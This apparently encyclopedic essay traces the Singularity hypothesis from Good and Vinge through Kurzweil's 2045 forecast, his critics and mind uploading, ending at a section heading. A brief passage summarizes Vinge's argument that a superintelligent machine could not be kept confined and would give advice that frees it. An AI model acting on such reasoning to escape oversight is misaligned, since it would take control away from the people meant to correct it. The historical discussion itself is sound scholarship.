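# The Singularity Hypothesis and Its Critics: Kurzweil, Mind Uploading and the Charge of Religion

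## The idea before 2000

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that accelerating technology, especially machine intelligence, will soon bring a change after which human affairs cannot go on as they were and nobody can predict what follows. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it between 1999 and 2005, combined it with the hope that people might live on as software, and predicted the Singularity for 2045. Journalists and critics soon replied that this was a religion rather than a forecast, and scholars of religion later took up the question. By 1993, however, two mathematicians, a statistician, and a roboticist had already stated most of the hypothesis, and they did not all mean the same thing by it.

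### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. The first person known to have applied it to technical progress was the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. His remark survives in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a year after his death. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology, and the changes it was making in human life, gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

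That is a single second-hand sentence about the pace of change, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. The idea that machines might overtake their makers already existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates it to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that a thinking machine would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Turing did not give a mechanism for a runaway, but Irving John Good did.

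Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He first wrote of an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He argued that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and from then on they would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines. Good thought this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

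Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good worked out a possible way to get there. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He wanted the world to end up with only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, and guessed that all of this would happen in 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but if it did, he expected machines to be fantastically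 useful for finding information and to produce translations, music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired.

The most quoted version of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first such machine, a better designer ought to be able to improve on it, though Good does not state this step. Its successors would be better designers still. Good writes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

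Good's argument is short, and much of its force comes from how he defines an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that beats every human at every intellectual task must also beat them at building machines. But the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, or that each round of improvement will be as large as the one before. Good estimated that one would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. He did not defend the second point, saying only that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, who traces the basic argument to Good, later spelled out its premises one by one.

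Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, Barrat complains that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out this condition. The condition is strange because Good expected people to have to ask the machine how to control it, which helps only if it is already docile. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers.

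Readers also tend to skip the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects it with Good's view that only better thinking could save people from the arms race, pollution and war. Good ended the same introduction by predicting that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", a joke that combines a line of Genesis with a stage device. Good was an atheist, though an unusual one. According to Barrat, he was a statistician who held that nobody should assign a belief a probability of exactly zero, and late in life he raised his figure for the existence of God to 0.1. By the late 1990s he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction".

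### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, reasoned from hardware rather than from a definition, as Good had. In an article of the late 1970s he imagined thinking machines that improved themselves and rose to a "super-consciousness". In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he compared the computing power of the brain with the growth in the power of computers, and concluded that supercomputers would reach the human level by 2010 if the trend held. He expected robots far more intelligent than people to come later. Humans could join them by uploading, which meant having their minds copied into machines, and those who did not would fall behind. As the book's title suggests, Moravec saw the robots as our children, and he thought parents should be content to see their children inherit. Ten years after the book, he moved his date for human-level machines to 2040.

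Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the event its name in a one-page column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that once people created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later he turned the column into an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, and the essay spread over the early internet.

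Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, claimed that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways this might happen: computers might "wake up", a large network together with its users might do the same, people might become so closely joined to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He expected a break, not just more progress, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each experiment has to take place in the real world. Humans can run experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to do this at much higher speed would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals.

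Vinge credited von Neumann and Good but thought neither had gone far enough. Von Neumann had used the word "singularity", but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. Good had described runaway machine intelligence but had not faced its consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought science-fiction writers had felt the problem first, when they tried to extrapolate honestly and kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

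Vinge gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years for the past thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast relied on the steady growth of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec. He expected software to take longer and involve many false starts.

More unusually, Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. A minority at a 1992 workshop had conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, which would mean that the machines of the day fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If that was right, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to doubt that machines could think, Vinge expected hardware curves to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because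 nobody would be able to automate the growing complexity of design. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever wake up. By listing signs that would count against his belief, Vinge was at least trying to make a forecast, but his test was loose because hardware curves might flatten for reasons unrelated to neurons.

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought that every advance in automation gave such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only let somebody else make the advance. He also did not believe that the machine could be kept confined. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would, over some years of the prisoner's own time, surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set the prisoner free. He thought rules built into the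 machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. He thought humanity might become physically extinct, and that this was not necessarily the most frightening outcome.

Even the good outcome worried Vinge. He thought immortality would be achievable, but that a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little fellow-feeling with the person it began as. His essay speaks of "transcendental events" and of a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and it closes by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, for whom God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension. Religious language was therefore in the founding texts well before anyone criticized them for it.

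### Three meanings of one word

By the end of the century, "Singularity" had several meanings. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a longtime advocate of the idea, sorted them into three. *Accelerating change* is the claim that technology speeds up along a fairly smooth curve, so that a careful forecaster can say roughly when things will arrive. Moravec's dates depend on this claim. The *event horizon*, named after the boundary of a black hole from which no light escapes, is Vinge's claim that prediction fails once minds greater than ours exist, because foreseeing what they will do would take a mind as good as theirs. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's process, in which machines able to design better machines improve themselves in ever faster rounds. Yudkowsky objected that people treated the three as a single theory even though their strongest versions contradict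 each other.

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 sees that the price of computing has fallen steadily for decades and predicts from this trend that a machine with human abilities will be affordable in 2030 and one a thousand times more capable in 2040. The first machine arrives on time and is better than any engineer at designing its successor. On the first meaning, the trend still holds, and the forecaster can still predict what investors will be able to buy in 2040. On the second, the trend is useless for prediction from 2030 onwards, because minds the forecaster cannot follow now make the decisions that affect it. The first two meanings therefore contradict each other about whether we can predict 2040. On the third, the forecast also fails, but in a definite direction, because the machine predicted for 2040 might arrive as early as 2031.

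The milder versions of the three ideas are compatible. Progress may speed up, clever machines may help to build cleverer ones, and the results may be hard to foresee. Vinge's essay draws on all three without obvious contradiction, because he relies on the hardware trend only up to the singularity. But he probably overstated how little we could predict beyond it. A participant in an online debate about his idea, preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, observed that other creatures survive with crude models of human behaviour that miss nearly everything about us. Humans might likewise grasp a few simple facts about their successors. This is a fair point, and it reduces the event horizon to a claim that our predictions would be limited, but leaves open how limited.

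The distinction matters for the religious comparison because an objection to one meaning may not apply to the others. Showing that exponential curves always flatten would weaken Moravec's predicted dates but barely affect Good's argument, which does not depend on such a curve. Good's intelligence explosion could in principle follow a century of stagnation.

### Extropians, transhumanists and Singularitarians

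Most of the people who took up these ideas in the 1990s were transhumanists, members of a loose movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and weak intellect. The liveliest group called themselves Extropians. Max More, a British-born philosopher, and the lawyer Tom Bell, under the pen name Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, choosing the name as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. An institute and an email list followed. Extropians were mostly libertarian and optimistic on principle, and they discussed life extension, nanotechnology, uploading and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The email list, though small, included posts by Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998.

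Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, introduced the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes the concept of a Singularity. It later came to mean someone who thinks people should work to bring the Singularity about, and to bring it about well. Yudkowsky set out this position in *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, the year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He insisted there that the Singularity was a secular and non-mystical event.

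### Rapture, apocalyptic, millenarian

Critics who compare the Singularity to a religion nearly always mean a religion that expects the end of the world as we know it. They use three terms.

Many American evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Christ will suddenly take believers, both living and dead, up to heaven before the end of the world and leave everyone else to face the disasters that follow. This sudden escape for the faithful alone sets the belief apart. It draws on a passage in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and its modern form goes back to nineteenth-century preachers.

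"Apocalyptic" comes from the Greek for an unveiling, and in everyday English it has come to mean little more than disastrous. Scholars use it more narrowly, for the belief that the present world will soon come to a foreordained end and be replaced by a perfect one. Believers look forward to the perfect world rather than the disaster. The best-known example is the Book of Revelation, in which plagues are followed by a new heaven and a new earth.

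Millenarians expect a collective and total salvation that will come soon and on earth. Unlike people awaiting the Rapture, they hope to live on a transformed earth rather than leave it. The name refers to the thousand years for which Christ reigns with his saints in Revelation, but the movements need not be Christian. Followers of the Ghost Dance, which spread among Native American peoples in 1890, expected the dead to return and their old way of life to be restored. Historians have also used the word for revolutionary movements with no god, so a critic can call the Singularity millenarian without accusing anyone of believing in the supernatural.

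## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the 2045 date

Ray Kurzweil came to the idea of the Singularity through product planning. He was born in New York in 1948 to a family that had fled Austria, and at twelve he was buying surplus electronics on Canal Street to build his own computing devices. As a student he wrote a program that matched high-school pupils to colleges and sold it to a publisher. He then made a career of getting machines to recognize patterns. *The Singularity*, a page in the online science magazine Edge, credits him with the first software that could read print in any typeface, the first machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people, and the first synthesizer that could recreate a grand piano. He founded and sold four companies in these fields. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said his family had taught him that every problem has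 a solution and that he could find it.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explains that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because engineers can't get them to work. In the 1970s he began to model how fast chips, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products for the parts that would exist when they went on sale. By the 1980s he was projecting the trends for their own sake. He ended his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), by predicting that before 2050 there would be machines whose intelligence nobody could tell from a person's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which made him famous well outside the computer industry, he proposed the law of accelerating returns to explain the trends and described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expanded the argument in a long essay in 2001, and in 2005 he set the date of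 the Singularity at 2045.

### From evolution to 2045

The law of accelerating returns is a claim about evolution, by which Kurzweil means any process that keeps what works and builds on it. Kurzweil (2004) says in *What's Your Law?* that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which then produce the next stage. Evolution made humans, humans made technology, and humans now use technology to make better technology. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005 they were designing new ones on workstations that worked out many of the details. Kurzweil concludes that the pace of evolution rises exponentially because each stage starts with better tools than the last.

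Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. He thinks this growing investment makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of computing power. Most people knew the trend as Moore's law, after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed in the 1960s and 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year or two. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected this to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. He expected computing to keep improving, because it had been improving long before chips existed. He plotted 49 machines, starting with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890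 US census, by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. The improvement had continued through five technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and by then portable radios with transistors were already on sale. Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes.

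To turn this trend into a date for machine intelligence, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, but allowed that a simulation reproducing every detail of every connection might need 10¹⁹. He did not think such differences mattered much. By the formula he fitted to data on 49 machines, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁹ less than nine years later.

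Kurzweil stressed that hardware alone would not make a mind. He thought the software would most likely come from scanning the brain in ever finer detail until engineers could copy its methods, a less ambitious proposal than uploading a particular person. He expected working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s and a computer that could pass the Turing test by 2029. He describes the test as questioning by a panel of experts, who must decide whether a hidden correspondent is human. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass by 2029, and between them they put up $20,000.

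Kurzweil reached the 2045 date by multiplying the computing power he expected $1,000 to buy by the world's expected spending on computing. He rates all human brains together at 10²⁶ calculations per second, counting ten billion people. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. He thought that was a deep enough change to call the Singularity. The choice of a billion as the threshold doesn't follow from the calculation, and on his fitted formula a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about seven years. The date is also less precise than a single year suggests. In the appendix to the same book, he has $1,000 reaching 10²⁶ around 2049, and the formula printed there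 gives about one-fortieth of that for 2045.

In I. J. Good's argument, machines that improve their own designs cause a break with what came before. Kurzweil instead uses them to answer the objection that progress must slow once it is too fast for people to follow. At that point, he argues, machines take over the work and the curve continues. He can therefore offer a date, whereas Vernor Vinge's version of the idea rules out, in principle, dating anything beyond the threshold.

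### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year and doubles every decade, it is 1,024 times as high after ten decades. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Counting each at its starting rate gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512), or 10,230 years, and a rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800.

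Kurzweil used the first method. He also says that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years, which is exact if the first decade counts double, the second fourfold, and the next five years eightfold (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). If the rate rises smoothly, it takes 30 years. The choice of method changes the headline figure by a factor of two at most, and does not affect his other claim, that this century will bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the last. Any consistent method gives that ratio, because the rate doubles ten times in a century.

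Far more depends on whether the rate doubles every decade. Kurzweil defends the doubling in two endnotes, using the time that inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years, the radio 31, and the World Wide Web 7. He calculates that this time shrank by about 0.6 percent a year at first, and by 7.4 percent a year between the mobile phone and the Web. He calls the last figure the current rate, and at that rate adoption times halve every nine years.

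So the doubling rests on the gap between two inventions. The same endnote gives an average of 1.6 percent a year for the whole period from the radio to the Web. At that pace, adoption times would halve only about every 44 years, and the twenty-first century would contain about 240 years of progress. Kurzweil can reply that the average is the wrong figure, since the time shrank faster across each gap than across the one before. A newer case falls between the two rates. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of American adults had used it by February 2024. At Kurzweil's rate, a quarter of the population would have used it within eight months, while at the long average this would have taken more than four years. But ChatGPT reached people on phones and computers they already owned, just as the Web ran at first over telephone lines. Speed of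 adoption may depend more on what is already in place than on how much progress an invention represents.

### A Singularity without a singularity

Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, though the name "singularity" suggests a quantity that does. If the stock of knowledge W grows in proportion to itself, then dW/dt = kW. The solution is W = W₀eᵏᵗ, where W₀ is the starting value. W doubles at regular intervals and is finite at any given time.

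Now suppose that knowledge also makes each researcher more productive, so that growth is proportional to the square of W, or dW/dt = kW². Dividing by W² and integrating gives 1/W₀ − 1/W = kt, and so W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kW₀), and at that moment W becomes infinite. Both kinds of growth look alike at first. With W₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, they go as follows:

| Years | dW/dt = kW | dW/dt = kW² |
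|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

In the second case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

Kurzweil considers this possibility in his appendix and rejects it. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite, and he says the data fit a double exponential. The doubling time of such a curve keeps shrinking, but the curve never becomes infinite, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. He gets this curve by taking the first equation as his basic model and letting spending on computing grow exponentially as well. He also derives it by supposing that knowledge has a network effect and grows in proportion to W times its own logarithm.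 In the main text he says that growth rates will remain finite and will look like a rupture only to people without enhanced brains.

In the first of these models, growth is faster than exponential because spending on computing also grows exponentially. If spending stopped growing that way, Kurzweil's equations would give ordinary exponential growth. The double exponential can also be checked, since his fitted formula predicts that the time for computing per dollar to double falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000, eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2045.

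Since the curve has no special point, Kurzweil has to define the Singularity by its effects. He calls it a future period in which change is so fast and deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, criticizes this definition as vaguer than the older one, the arrival of machine superintelligence. The criticism is fair, and because the definition is vague, the date has to come from a threshold Kurzweil chose.

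### S-curves and the missing knee

Exponential growth in the real world usually stops. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until food and space run out, and a graph of their numbers looks like a stretched letter S. The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, argued against him that an exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve, and that the two are hard to tell apart at that stage. The difference is indeed small at first. When a standard S-curve has reached a tenth of its final height, it is only about ten percent below the exponential it started on.

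Kurzweil agrees that particular technologies follow S-curves, and he counts both the vacuum tube and Moore's law as examples. But he argues that as one technology flattens, investors and engineers put their effort into the next, so the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. The limit that stops a rabbit population does not apply, in his view, because an evolutionary process draws on its own growing store of methods. He accepts that physics sets a final limit, but he does not expect it to constrain computing until late this century. He estimates that a one-kilogram computer that stays cool could in theory perform 10⁴² calculations per second.

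This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the end of Moore's law settles the question, but it is weaker as proof that the next technology will always arrive. The computing chart contains only four shifts from one technology to the next, all in one industry whose customers were eager to pay for them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who agrees with much of Kurzweil's outlook, wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that he could not share Kurzweil's optimism about technology. Aaronson sees human progress as a few fragile victories that could easily have gone the other way, while Kurzweil treats even the Great Depression as a slight deviation from a smooth curve. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on a University of Southern California website, similarly complains that Kurzweil presents the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, not merely likely. He does call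 the Singularity the "inexorable result" of his law.

Modis also objected to Kurzweil's claim that technology is just reaching the "knee" of its curve, where slow growth turns explosive. An exponential has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. On a chart that goes up to 1,000, a quantity that keeps doubling seems to take off at about the seventh doubling. On a chart that goes up to a million, it seems to take off at about the seventeenth.

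Kurzweil's own definition partly answers this objection, because he calls the knee the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable, and that depends on the observer. He illustrates it with a lake whose owner sees lily pads covering less than one percent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later the pads cover the lake and the fish are dead. This story does have a special moment, because the lake has a limited size and the owner cares about his fish, but the lake's size also stops the lilies from spreading. In his other favourite story, the inventor of chess asks for one grain of rice on the first square, doubled on each square after that, and the emperor ends up bankrupt or the inventor beheaded. Kurzweil tells both stories to show how exponential growth surprises people, but in both of them the growth ends.

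### Milestones and a chart that ends today

In his broadest chart, Kurzweil tries to cover the whole history of life and technology, which has no natural unit of measurement as computing does. He plots milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall along a straight line that runs down towards the present.

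PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, argued that Kurzweil could get any curve he liked on his chart by choosing which events to count. A list may lump ten thousand years of toolmaking into a single event and then give the telephone, the computer and the personal computer a point each. People remember the recent past in more detail, so recent events crowd together whether or not anything has sped up. *i robot*, a profile of Kurzweil, reports Myers's broader view that futurists like Kurzweil rely on junk science and don't understand basic biology.

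Kurzweil anticipated this objection. In 2005 he compiled fifteen lists, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same line with more scatter. Modis had merged such lists into 28 clusters of events, which also followed the line. This shows that Kurzweil did not rig the chart, but it doesn't rule out a bias common to all the lists, whose compilers all lived in the late twentieth century. Modis warned that it might be wrong to treat every event as equally important. He also found that an S-curve fitted the milestones, and on that curve the pace of change was already near its peak.

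Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, had praised *The Singularity Is Near* in a blurb printed at the front of the book. His 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* makes a simpler objection to the same chart. The horizontal axis measures time back from the present, so the line has to run towards the present. A chart drawn in 1900 with the milestones that mattered then, some a thousand years old, some a hundred and some ten, would show the same shrinking gaps, and its line would point to 1900. Kelly argued that a chart like this, drawn at any moment in history, would show the great change about to arrive.

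Kelly is right about the chart, but Kurzweil's best defence is that he doesn't need it for his dates. He took 2045 from the price of computing plotted against ordinary calendar years, and that plot would look the same whoever drew it. In his epilogue he also falls back on the image of the event horizon, where nothing is infinite. This lets him keep the word "singularity", but it also means the Singularity might never have a date, because an observer who moves closer to a horizon finds another one farther on.

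### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later funded a large institute of brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *Technology Review*. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not for a very long time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to the summary, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would work by 2045.

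They argued mainly that scientific understanding does not speed up the way chips do, because each discovery about a complicated natural system uncovers more that needs explaining. They called this the complexity brake. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more," since closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. They also argued that Kurzweil's law described a trend that could end, not a law of nature.

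Kurzweil replied a week later in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He began by saying that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thought the same was true of thousands of competing engineers. As evidence of progress in software, he cited a report to the US president about a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

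Kurzweil answered Allen's "complexity brake" by arguing that the genome must contain the brain's design. By his estimate, the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once repetitions are removed, about a hundred million times less than it would take to record every connection in an adult brain. He concluded that most of the variation that worried Allen must come from a few simple rules applied repeatedly, with chance filling in the details, and that scientists only need to find the rules.

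Myers had already attacked a version of this in 2010. He said that a genome is not a plan of a brain, and that it produces a brain only when proteins and cells interact through years of development, which nobody knows how to compute. Kurzweil's book partly answers a similar point from another biologist by arguing that adding the molecules that read the DNA barely increases the amount of design information. That may be so, but a small amount of information can still be hard to discover. Kurzweil's own passage on data compression illustrates this. The first million bits of pi look random, and most compression programs would fail to shorten them, although the phrase "pi to a million bits" describes them completely. The brain could likewise have a short description that takes centuries to discover.

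AI advanced in the 2020s without this dispute being settled. Developers trained large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the resulting systems learned to converse and write programs without anyone having to scan a brain. Allen and Greaves had considered building intelligence from scratch but underestimated its prospects. Kurzweil had described something close to the method in his 2001 essay, where he wrote of training massive neural networks to understand language and then having them "read all of the world's literature". But he called copying the brain the most compelling route. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it mattered much less for AI than either side assumed in 2011.

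### How the forecasts have done

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed the 147 forecasts for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 percent. The science journalist John Rennie objected in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that many of the forecasts were either obvious or so loosely worded that hardly any outcome could refute them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the forecasts. They found roughly half of those for 2009 true, which Armstrong thought impressive for guesses made ten years ahead, though far below 86 percent. The forecasts for 2019 did considerably worse, with volunteers judging more than half of them plainly false.

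Some of Kurzweil's predictions can be judged without a panel. In the early 2000s he wrongly predicted that computers would disappear by 2009, because glasses and contact lenses would write images straight onto the retina and provide complete virtual reality. At a conference in 2003 the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight, and Kurzweil countered that such drugs would take five to ten years. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss eighteen years later, in 2021. It reduces appetite rather than blocking the gene Kurzweil had in mind. His estimate was too short but much closer than Watson's. He also expected desktop factories in the 2020s that could make almost any product out of cheap raw materials, and by late 2026 nobody had built anything like one.

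He did better on supercomputers. In 2001 he reported IBM's plan for a machine that would reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005, and IBM got there in 2008. He predicted 10¹⁶, his estimate for the brain, for the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer reached it in 2011.

The price of computing, the trend he used for 2045, fell more slowly than he predicted. His curve had $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. Nvidia's best graphics card for home computers in late 2022 cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10¹³, more than a hundred times fewer. Using lower-precision arithmetic, which suits neural networks, would narrow the gap but not close it. The rate of improvement is a more serious problem. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing per dollar doubled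 about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's forecast required it to double in less than one year, and ever faster after that. At the pace Epoch AI measured, $1,000 would not buy the capacity of all human brains until the 2120s.

AI developers made up for this by spending vastly more on hardware and finding better algorithms. The slower curve therefore considerably weakens Kurzweil's derivation of the 2045 date. It weakens his 2029 forecast much less, because that forecast was always about what machines would be able to do.

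Kurzweil has not changed either date. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated both 2029 and 2045, but predicted that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045, rather than the billionfold he had predicted earlier. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025, he was just as confident, and added that in the early 2030s medicine would begin adding at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they lived.

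The 2029 forecast sounded eccentric in 1999 but no longer does. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked judges to hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, which runs until the end of 2029, sets a harder test in which three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece.

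## Uploading the mind: the proposal, the objections and the state of the science

Uploading would turn faster computers into a means of personal survival. A mind running as software could move to a new machine when the old one wore out, keep backups, and speed up as the hardware improved. Scholars of religion later compared this with resurrection. Moravec (1989) gave a more competitive reason for uploading in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to far cleverer machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

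### Moravec's operation

Moravec imagined the transfer as surgery. The patient lies awake next to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind but with no program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, recording the chemistry and the pulses between neurons, and the surgeon writes a program that models this layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's.

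Then, while the patient holds down a button, electrodes send the program's signals to the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's own. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next one. Eventually the skull is empty. The old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes up in a new one. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* gives a variant that replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, and later writers usually describe replacing one neuron at a time.

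The procedure is both a proposal and an argument that the patient survives. The patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, so nobody can point to the moment of death. But the button proves less than it seems to, because if the program sends exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whether or not anything has.

Moravec wrote that an uploaded person could turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster, or store copies in so many places that permanent death became "highly unlikely". But he also expected uploaded people to trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly what had happened to others. Life, death and identity would then lose their present meaning, he wrote, which makes uploading an odd choice for someone who wants to go on living as themselves.

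### Nanobots and the Oxford roadmap

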